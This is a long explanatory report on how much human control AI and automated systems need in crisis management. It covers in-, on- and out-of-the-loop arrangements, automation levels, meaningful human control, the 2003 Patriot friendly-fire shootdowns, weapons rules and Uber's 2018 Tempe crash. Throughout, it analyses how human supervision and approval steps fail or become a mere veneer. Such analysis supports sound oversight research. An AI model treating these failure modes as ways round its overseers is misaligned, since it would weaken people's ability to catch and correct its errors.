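# How much human control AI needs in crisis management and emergency response

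## Emergencies, AI and the meaning of human control

Emergency services, civil protection agencies and relief organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast hazards, sort information and, in some cases, start a response. For each use, someone has to decide how much control people keep. The most obvious constraint is time. Once an earthquake has begun, an alert can reach people some distance away only seconds before the strong shaking does, and an official who stopped to read it first would use up the warning time. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a valley ahead of a rising river usually have hours. That gives a forecaster, a mayor and a police chief time to debate the order, which matters because a mistaken one empties hospitals and puts thousands of people on the road unnecessarily. Most uses of AI in disasters fall somewhere between these two cases. The decision also depends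 on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person with the chance to check would catch it.

### Emergencies, crises and the work AI does in them

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review for the European Commission by SAPEA, the advisory body of Europe's science academies, distinguishes emergencies from crises. An emergency is a serious situation that needs immediate action, of a kind that recurs often enough for professionals to prepare for it. A crisis is a severe threat to a society's values or functioning that people must respond to under deep uncertainty. The review then uses the two words flexibly, but the difference matters for human control. House fires, cardiac arrests and river floods happen often enough that a service can rehearse them, collect data on them and test beforehand what a machine may do alone. In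 the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, services had no comparable record to work from. According to SAPEA, AI models do best on hazards that recur frequently in similar settings and have traditionally done badly outside the range of their training data, though researchers have made progress with rare tropical cyclones. Limits that people set in advance are therefore more reliable in an emergency than in a crisis.

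The uses of AI in crisis management range from well established to experimental. Weather forecasting is among the most mature. SAPEA reports that AI models outperform the best conventional ones on global forecasts up to ten days ahead. Computer vision maps flooded streets and damaged buildings from satellite and drone images. Other software helps call-takers classify emergency calls, or steers drones and robots into places too dangerous for rescuers. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, summarise field reports and suggest options to crisis staff. SAPEA's definition of AI excludes fixed "if this, then that" rules unless a system combines them with learning or reasoning. This distinction matters little for human control, because an official has no more time to object to a warning sent automatically by a simple rule than to one sent by a neural network.

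### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms are most common in discussions of the level of control, meaning how much of a decision people keep. All three contain the word "loop", which probably comes from control engineering, where a system measures its state, adjusts, and measures again.

With a human in the loop, the system proposes actions but takes none until a person approves. Software might suggest that a caller is describing a cardiac arrest, and the ambulance leaves only when a dispatcher agrees. This keeps authority with a person, but Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Let Me Take Over* that requiring human input at every step can create a bottleneck, and that the person may lack the information or the alternatives to change anything.

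With a human on the loop, the system acts within set limits while a person watches and can override it by rejecting or reversing what it does. The limits usually include an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions its designers built it to work in, such as daylight and light wind for a search drone. One supervisor can then look after several machines, and engineers call the number a person can handle at once the span of control. But the supervisor has to keep track of the machines and their surroundings, and trust the machines about as much as they deserve. According to Methnani and colleagues, people who trust a system too much rarely step in, and people who distrust it step in too often.

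When a human is out of the loop, the system acts without routine supervision, though people set its limits and can switch it off. This suits situations where people lack the knowledge or the reaction time to respond well. Methnani and colleagues give the example of driver-assistance systems that take over to prevent a collision. But over time people's skills fade and their attention drifts, so the person who must take over when the system fails is poorly prepared to do it. SAPEA reads the EU's AI Act as forbidding this arrangement for high-risk uses, including those in emergency response.

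The distinction between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is less clear when an action is quick and irreversible. An operator who monitors an alert system and can stop it is, by definition, on the loop. But nobody can recall a message that has already reached a million phones, so the operator was out of the loop for that message and can only stop later ones.

The level of human control over a system does not have to be fixed. Methnani and colleagues favour "variable autonomy", in which an operator takes over some or all of a system's functions, or hands them back, as conditions change. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) call the idea potentially useful where a person can understand what is happening and exercise judgement quickly enough. In many emergencies, an operator cannot do this.

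### Ten levels and four stages

A finer scale comes from undersea engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how a person could operate the arms and sensors of a remote undersea vehicle with a computer's help, and set out ten ways of dividing the work. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) condensed the scale into the form in which it is now best known. The table paraphrases that form and loosely matches each level to the nearest of the three arrangements.

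| Level | What the computer does | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | Fully manual |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
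| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its program so determines | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop, with no human check |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for emergency work because it changes what happens when a person doesn't respond. If a dispatcher is too busy with another call to consider a proposed action, a level 5 system doesn't carry it out, but a level 6 system does.

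The ten levels mostly describe the choice of an action. Parasuraman and colleagues extended this by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Under this model, they should first judge a design by its effects on the people who work with it: their mental workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They should then consider the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

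Suppose a fire service mounts cameras on hilltop towers and runs software that looks for smoke in the pictures. Gathering is almost fully automated, since the cameras turn and record day and night without anyone pointing them. Analysis is highly automated too, because the software compares successive frames and marks those that probably show smoke. Choosing is at level 4, with a duty officer who looks at the marked picture, rules out fog or dust, checks it against incoming calls and decides what to send. Acting is at level 1, because the officer picks up a radio and a crew drives to the hill. The system as a whole therefore has no single level. If the service allowed the software to launch a reconnaissance drone unless the officer objected within thirty seconds, choosing and acting would rise to level 6 for the drone but stay the same for the fire engines.

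The example also shows a weakness in the phrase "human in the loop". The officer reviews only the pictures that the software has marked, and so has no control over the fires it misses unless somebody also watches the raw footage or a passer-by reports the fire.

Psychologists call the human side of this problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or to miss what the machine missed. An officer may send engines to a cloud of dust because the software labelled it smoke, or stop watching the ridge because the software has marked no pictures for an hour. A good system may make this worse, since someone who has confirmed two hundred correct detections in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which overseers failed to notice wrong outputs or to intervene effectively,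 and cases where they added errors and biases of their own.

Scales of automation have drawn criticism for decades, and the main complaint is especially relevant to disasters. SAPEA objects that these scales assume a single operator and a stable context. That assumption suited one engineer operating one undersea arm, but in a flood, several agencies and many machines act at once while conditions change by the hour. More autonomy in one place can then leave people elsewhere unaware of what is happening or working against each other. Manheim and Homewood trace related criticisms to the idea of a single loop that a person is either in or out of. They argue that such models describe deciding and acting in detail, but that failures mostly arise earlier, when people are trying to make sense of their situation. In a reply to their colleague Kaber, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning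 agree that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions differ from real-life observations.

These are strong objections to using the scales to predict how well people and machines will perform together, but much weaker objections to using them to describe who may act. Even in a control room with six agencies and a dozen tools, somebody has to write down whether a given tool may send a given message without approval, and whether a person's silence counts as consent. "Level 5" and "level 6" answer those questions clearly. SAPEA itself acknowledges that the level models map cleanly onto the way information moves through a crisis, from acquisition to execution. But the levels cannot show whether the person with the right to approve is in a position to judge.

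### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have taken up that problem under the name "meaningful human control". Campaigners and diplomats brought the phrase into the debate about autonomous weapons to demand that people, not algorithms, remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them, but they had no detailed theory of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds one from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. In their account, people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting out of a phobia is not responsible by this standard, because good reasons to act otherwise have no effect on the behaviour, even though the person's mind causes it. The paper extends the account to the machines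 through which people act and sets out two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well until researchers found that it was detecting snow, which happened to lie behind most of the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A damage-mapping model that had learned to recognise blue tarpaulins instead of broken roofs would fail in the same way, missing the damage wherever nobody had yet handed out tarpaulins.

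Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. Similarly, we blame a drunk driver who was incapable at the moment of the crash because he had chosen to drink beforehand. The same person must understand both the system and their own responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. All of them mean well, but none satisfies the condition. A software vendor and a fire service could easily split this understanding in the same way.

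A person who presses "approve" may therefore lack meaningful control. Approval may cover only a minor part of the process, while the decisive part, such as selecting which cases reach the screen, happens elsewhere. The person may also have too little information, no alternative to choose, or little understanding of what the system can and cannot do. For example, a duty officer at three in the morning may have forty marked pictures to review each hour, ten seconds for each, and no way to request a second camera angle. In such cases approval adds what Manheim and Homewood call "a veneer of human oversight" to a process that is essentially automated. Gaube and colleagues write of an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. This is worse than having no approver, because the approver can also be blamed for harm they could not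 prevent.

Meaningful human control does not require anyone to be close to the action in time or space. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a highly autonomous system could remain under such control if its designers and users understood it, accepted responsibility for it and confined it to suitable work. People can also change a machine's surroundings instead of the machine itself, for instance by giving automated cars separate lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. An earthquake alert that no one approves could in principle count as under meaningful human control, provided that seismologists chose the threshold for sending it, know how often it will be wrong and answer for the result. People would then do much of their work outside emergencies. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which stops or corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people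 study a system's performance over weeks and retrain or redesign it.

The theory has practical limits. A system under meaningful human control can still serve a bad purpose. Whose reasons count is also open to dispute. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes up a distinction by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio between proximal reasons, such as an intention to brake now, and distal ones, which lie further from the action. A system can follow proximal reasons and still fail distal ones. A tool that always sends the nearest ambulance does what the dispatcher wants at that moment, but it may leave half a city without cover, which the ambulance service never wanted. Finally, the theory sets no threshold for tracking and tracing. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes them as high-level design requirements and says engineers still lacked the general system properties needed to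 put them into practice. SAPEA borrows one proposal from this literature, a "moral operational design domain" that states where a system ought and ought not to work. It also names some decisions that it would keep from AI altogether.

### The missing evidence on crisis applications

Whether a level of control is adequate for a particular job is partly an empirical question, and SAPEA looked at the research. It notes a lot of work on establishing control in other fields, citing two publications on weapons systems, one on automated vehicles and one on health. But it writes that "there appears to be no evidence as yet on adequate control levels" for the different uses of AI in crisis management.

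The way the review was produced justifies that cautious wording. The European Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre requested it, and eight experts from universities and research institutes in Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain wrote it, chaired by Tina Comes of the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology. They took less than six months, compared with about nine to twelve for a full SAPEA review, and published it on 11 December 2025. SAPEA calls the review "targeted". It draws on peer-reviewed work and on reports from outside the academic journals, with priority for recent publications on AI. A full systematic review would have set out its search terms and its rules for including studies, and accounted for what it found. A Cardiff University team did search the literature, and SAPEA published the result separately as an "introductory narrative review",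 which summarises recent review papers and organisations' reports.

The annex on the review's process mentions no search specifically on levels of control. According to the annex, the working group added information on the three arrangements after the expert workshop that served as the peer review, held on 6 October 2025. The 17 invited experts may therefore never have commented on the passage that contains the finding. The safest reading is that eight well-placed specialists knew of no such evidence in late 2025, though a longer search could still find some.

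The finding is also limited to evidence about how much control is adequate. Many studies, including dozens cited by SAPEA, measure how accurately a model predicts a flood or detects damage. To test adequate control, a study would have to compare the same tool at two levels of control, such as requiring a dispatcher's approval and allowing only a veto, and record what happened to the people in danger. Gaube and colleagues likewise define effective oversight as reducing the likelihood and severity of harm. Research on weapons, vehicles and hospitals can suggest what such a comparison might show, but it cannot replace one. SAPEA warns that urgency, time pressure and complexity set crises apart from other fields. A check that works for a radiologist reading a scan in a quiet room may therefore not work for a flood forecaster watching several rivers rise at night.

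## Weapons: air defence and the rules on autonomous force

Air defence is the military task most like sending an earthquake alert, because an incoming missile can leave people a minute or less to respond. Armies have therefore used systems for decades that detect, classify and fire at approaching objects with little human help. One of them, the US Army's Patriot, killed three allied airmen in two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both times, trained crews were watching and had the power to stop it. British and American investigators later reconstructed what the crews saw and did, leaving an unusually clear record of how supervision can fail.

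### How Patriot classifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a crew watches symbols on a screen. When the radar picks up an object, the computer compares its flight with stored descriptions of threats. The battery also sends a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) radio query, which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. An object that flies like a missile and gives no answer appears on the screen as a hostile missile.

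Hawley (2017) draws in *Patriot Wars* on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on Patriot and other Army air defences. He explains that an operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. These modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Very little at that altitude could be mistaken for a warhead, and commanders would have tolerated mistakes in a nuclear war. Patriot works in lower airspace, which is more crowded and ambiguous, so units were at first instructed not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for step-by-step human approval, and crews switched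 the mode on. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. He warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but the Army went on to reduce its crews' experience and training. In the terms used for civilian machines, the Army had moved the software outside its operational design domain.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the accident that followed.

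A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles picked up the Tornado. Its descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and so would threaten the battery. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The battery sent an encrypted IFF query but got no reply because the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted check that all coalition aircraft used.

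The crew therefore saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The crew had very little in the control station to check the symbol against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had no wide picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their drills had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have survived, because its flight path was about to change and the computer would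 then have reclassified it.

US Central Command reached a compatible conclusion. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, its investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, so the procedures led to the shot.

The accounts differ on how automatic that shot was. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile, while Hawley blames the habit of running Patriot in automatic mode. The difference matters less for human control than one might expect, because a crew asked to approve the shot would have relied on the same symbol as a crew able to veto it.

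### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Crews kept their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". In principle, this restored human approval.

It failed on 2 April, when two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. One battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile. Each report made operators at all three places more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles to be launched. Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets, was killed.

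The two batteries were a poor check on each other. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". A single fault could therefore cause false tracks at both batteries, and the operators counted these as two pieces of evidence.

Hawley gives a different account of the order to fire. He writes that the tactical director at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The director did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit, but its seeker found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, nobody consciously decided to fire, because the safeguard made an order to get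 ready work as an order to shoot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley calls that hindsight, and Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

### The limits of adding human control

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating rules suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, nine enemy ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even very rare errors were likely to kill someone.

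Suppose the radars observed friendly aircraft a million times, and the software mistook one observation in 100,000 for a missile. That would produce ten false missiles. Even if the software also identified all nine real ones, a crew that believed every missile symbol would be wrong more than half the time. The crew could not see this from the screen, and if they had met only real attacks in training, they would expect most of the symbols to be real.

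The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and any slower procedure had to be weighed against that success. In 1991, a software timing error kept a Patriot system from intercepting a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, and no further missiles arrived, so the effect of the restriction on missile defence was not tested.

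Hawley is also less hopeful about operators than the Defense Science Board is. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". American rules already required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined it, and in Hawley's experience it could mean little more than somebody at the console. He now doubts that any amount of training makes such supervision reliable.

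*Machine Failing* puts most of the blame on decisions made before the war. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in training. By the time soldiers could try the software, its basic design was too expensive to change. The study concludes that even experienced crews would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. This is convincing for the Tornado but less so for the F/A-18, since a director who remembered what automatic mode did could have prepared the launchers in some other way, or waited.

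More time and a human decision do not solve the problem by themselves. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about four minutes after it appeared on radar. People made that decision, but several of the crew had reported the climbing airliner as descending. *Machine Failing* cites later analyses that blamed overloaded operators and unwieldy displays. In December 2024 another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists many causes, some of them systemic.

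### Control before the trigger

Before the crews sat down at their consoles in 2003, other people had chosen the classification criteria, planned the training and put the communications equipment on a later shipment. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, one of the two works on weapons that SAPEA cites, Ekelhof (2019) argues more generally for examining such earlier decisions. Because nobody knew what meaningful human control meant in practice, she examined how armed forces select and attack targets. Her 2018 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control*, notes that the debate usually focuses on the operator and the weapon.

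NATO doctrine divides targeting into six phases, from setting objectives to assessing the results. In a planned air strike, staff may spend days choosing a target, checking that it is lawful, estimating the harm to civilians and matching a weapon to it. The pilot may then release a guided bomb through cloud at coordinates supplied by others, knowing less about the target than almost anyone else involved. Ekelhof concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* makes a similar argument using an imagined strike that kills six noncombatants. It considers what control the weapon's designers and the planner who allowed it into that area had, as well as the operator.

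Someone with current information still has to be able to intervene, because circumstances change after the planners have finished. A staff officer could have narrowed Patriot's criteria months in advance, but could not have known that a Tornado's transponder would fail on a particular night in 2003, and the crew never received that information.

### Strict control with agreed exceptions

The other work SAPEA cites, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020), examines when such a late check is necessary. It starts from three purposes that human control should serve. A person should be able to stop a malfunction from harming civilians, should be answerable if the weapon breaks the law, and should decide whether to kill, because leaving that choice to a machine violates human dignity.

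Amoroso and Tamburrini then consider three policies that would apply a single rule to every weapon. The first, "boxed autonomy", for which they cite Ekelhof among others, lets a weapon choose targets within an area, period and set of target types that people have fixed beforehand. Their counterexample is the Harpy NG, which can patrol for hours in search of targets while civilians move into the area. The second, a ban on all autonomy in choosing and attacking targets, would outlaw defences against incoming shells that armies have long accepted. The third, human supervision with a veto, may become a formality as weapons get faster. They therefore adapt five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and attach different conditions to them.

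| Level | Division of work | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | By agreed exception, for targets planned in advance or in highly structured settings such as the high seas |
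| L4 | A program selects and attacks while a person can override it | By agreed exception, for purely defensive systems aimed at objects, away from concentrations of civilians |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Only if limits on time and space are so tight that each decision is still traceable to a person |

States would have to agree on the exceptions internationally, and any weapon they had not discussed would stay at L1 or L2. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, write the exceptions as if-then rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. For example, if a system only defends against objects and works in a sufficiently structured setting, then supervision with a veto is enough. Features that make behaviour harder to predict,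 such as learning or swarming, count in favour of stricter control. Amoroso and Tamburrini also call for displays that explain why the machine has chosen a target, and for training in how it can go wrong. The ICRC has proposed a looser scheme, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and allow the rest under constraints.

Under these rules, Patriot would qualify for L4 if judged by its purpose in Iraq, which was to shoot down missiles. But the people it killed were in aircraft that its software had labelled as missiles, so a rule about what a weapon targets is only as reliable as the weapon's ability to identify its targets. The requirement for a structured environment works better, because airspace with 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile is not structured. A reviewer who applied it honestly would have refused the exception or first demanded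 safe corridors for friendly aircraft.

Britain has already applied a stricter rule to one weapon, its Brimstone missile. An early version searched for targets on its own, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow. The Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser.

### Experiments on automation bias

Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject L3 and L4 as general policies because of automation bias, which they say gets demonstrably worse when a person can only override. They cite an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), *Does automation bias decision-making?*, in which volunteers did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and did worse on the monitoring task than people without it. They also followed its wrong advice even when other,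 accurate instruments contradicted it. But the study compared having an aid with having none, so it does not show whether a veto produces more bias than a duty to approve.

A later study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), came closer to Patriot's problem by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make a crew more trusting without making it better at spotting errors. But the participants were members of the public at a screen, under no threat of attack, and the experiment predates the AI systems of 2026. Its findings are more useful for deciding whom to train, and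 how thoroughly, than for choosing a level of control.

### The rules in December 2026

The main American rule is a Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not oblige anyone to approve each shot. The 2012 version allowed supervised systems to defend bases and vehicles with people in them against attacks too fast or too numerous for manual control, as long as the systems did not select people as targets. It also let senior officials approve exceptions to its limits. The revision kept the human judgment standard and the senior review process. Patriot's automatic mode would easily fit within these rules.

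Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. In 2019 its members adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed negotiating a binding agreement on meaningful human control, but major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed new regulation. Under a mandate from 2023, government experts were to draft elements of a possible agreement, without prejudging whether it would be binding, and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

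In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of their meeting. The evidence for a broader understanding is weaker. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) cites US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in talks that month that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after those talks contained the agreement, and "involved" could cover very different levels of control, including the level both Patriot crews had.

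### What carries over to civil emergencies

The time pressure in air defence carries over most directly to emergency response. A dispatcher with a caller on the line, or an engineer watching a dam, may have about as long to decide as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and may see only what the software displays. Giving that person the power to approve or veto the software's decisions achieves little unless they have a second source of information that does not share the software's faults. Two flood gauges of the same make, clogged by the same debris, would mislead a control room much as the two Patriot batteries misled their headquarters.

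The lesson about training also applies to emergency services. If every drill simulates a real disaster, staff learn to assume that the alarm is always right. Drills should include false alerts, in roughly the proportion that staff will meet at work. They should also cover each mode of the system, so that staff do not trigger an action by giving what they think is a routine instruction.

Most emergencies involve no deliberate enemy. Opponents in war try to surprise and deceive a weapon, which is one reason Amoroso and Tamburrini distrust limits set in advance. An earthquake does not adapt to defeat a detector, so testing on past events is more useful. The exception is a crisis that people have caused or want to exploit. SAPEA warns that the false satellite-navigation signals used against military drones may also threaten drones in other kinds of crisis.

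The legal and moral case for strict human control of weapons applies only partly to emergency services. That case draws on the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive harm to civilians, and on the argument that a machine should never decide to kill. An automatic warning to take cover involves no such decision, and a mistaken warning usually does far less harm than a mistaken missile. Emergency services still need someone who can catch errors and someone who can answer for them. Meeting those needs doesn't always require a person to approve each action, so a default of human approval would need a separate justification for each civil use.

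## Automated vehicles: backup drivers and remote operators

A person can supervise an automated car from the driver's seat or from an office on another continent. Official records document failures of both arrangements. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a backup driver responsible for only one car was looking away just before it hit a pedestrian. In San Francisco in December 2025, a power cut caused Waymo's driverless cars to send more requests than its remote staff could answer promptly, and stopped cars obstructed an ambulance and fire crews. Because the San Francisco failure happened during a civil emergency, it is more direct evidence for emergency services than anything in air defence.

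### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the car may steer and brake, but the driver must always watch the road. At level 3, the driver may look away while the system drives, but must take over when it signals. At levels 4 and 5, nobody in the car has to watch or take over, because the system must be able to reach a safe stop by itself. A level 4 car drives itself only within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, such as one city in ordinary weather. A level 5 car could drive itself anywhere.

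These levels specify who has a duty but don't establish that people can perform it. The car in Tempe was a test vehicle for a system that Uber eventually wanted to run without a driver. Because the system was unfinished, Uber required an operator to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel, and intervene in an emergency. Her duty was much like a level 2 driver's.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

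On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's modified Volvo struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and footage from an inward-facing camera. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

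| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; software labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Relabels her an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
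| 1.5 | Labels her unknown and partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle fully in the car's path; starts a one-second delay | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the label. A few seconds of those positions would have shown that she was moving steadily from left to right and was about to enter the car's lane. Instead, after each new label, the software treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane.

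Uber deliberately made the software wait one second after detecting an emergency before acting, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it slowed the car gently and sounded an alert. The software had been tracking something for more than five seconds when the operator got her first warning, 0.2 seconds before the collision.

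Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The operator was streaming a television show and had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the investigators treat such distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. Uber had reason to expect this, since its cameras had recorded 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use in the year before the crash. Supervisors still rarely reviewed the footage, and about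 five months before the crash the company had cut the crew from two people to one.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The operator broke a clear rule, but Uber's system was safe only if operators always followed that rule. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. They had already decided that they had no basis for charging Uber.

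Uber later removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's automatic braking on, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds. The first two changes made the car less dependent on the operator, so they would have helped even if the operator had never looked up.

### How long drivers need to take back control

Unlike the operator in Tempe, who was supposed to be watching already, a level 3 driver may be reading when the signal to take over comes. Many experiments have measured how long the switch takes. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive a simulator at about 70 miles per hour and asked them to take over from the automation when nothing was wrong. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was roughly 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to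 do and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest drivers matter more to a designer than the median, because a system that allowed six seconds would give at least half of the drivers who were reading too little time.

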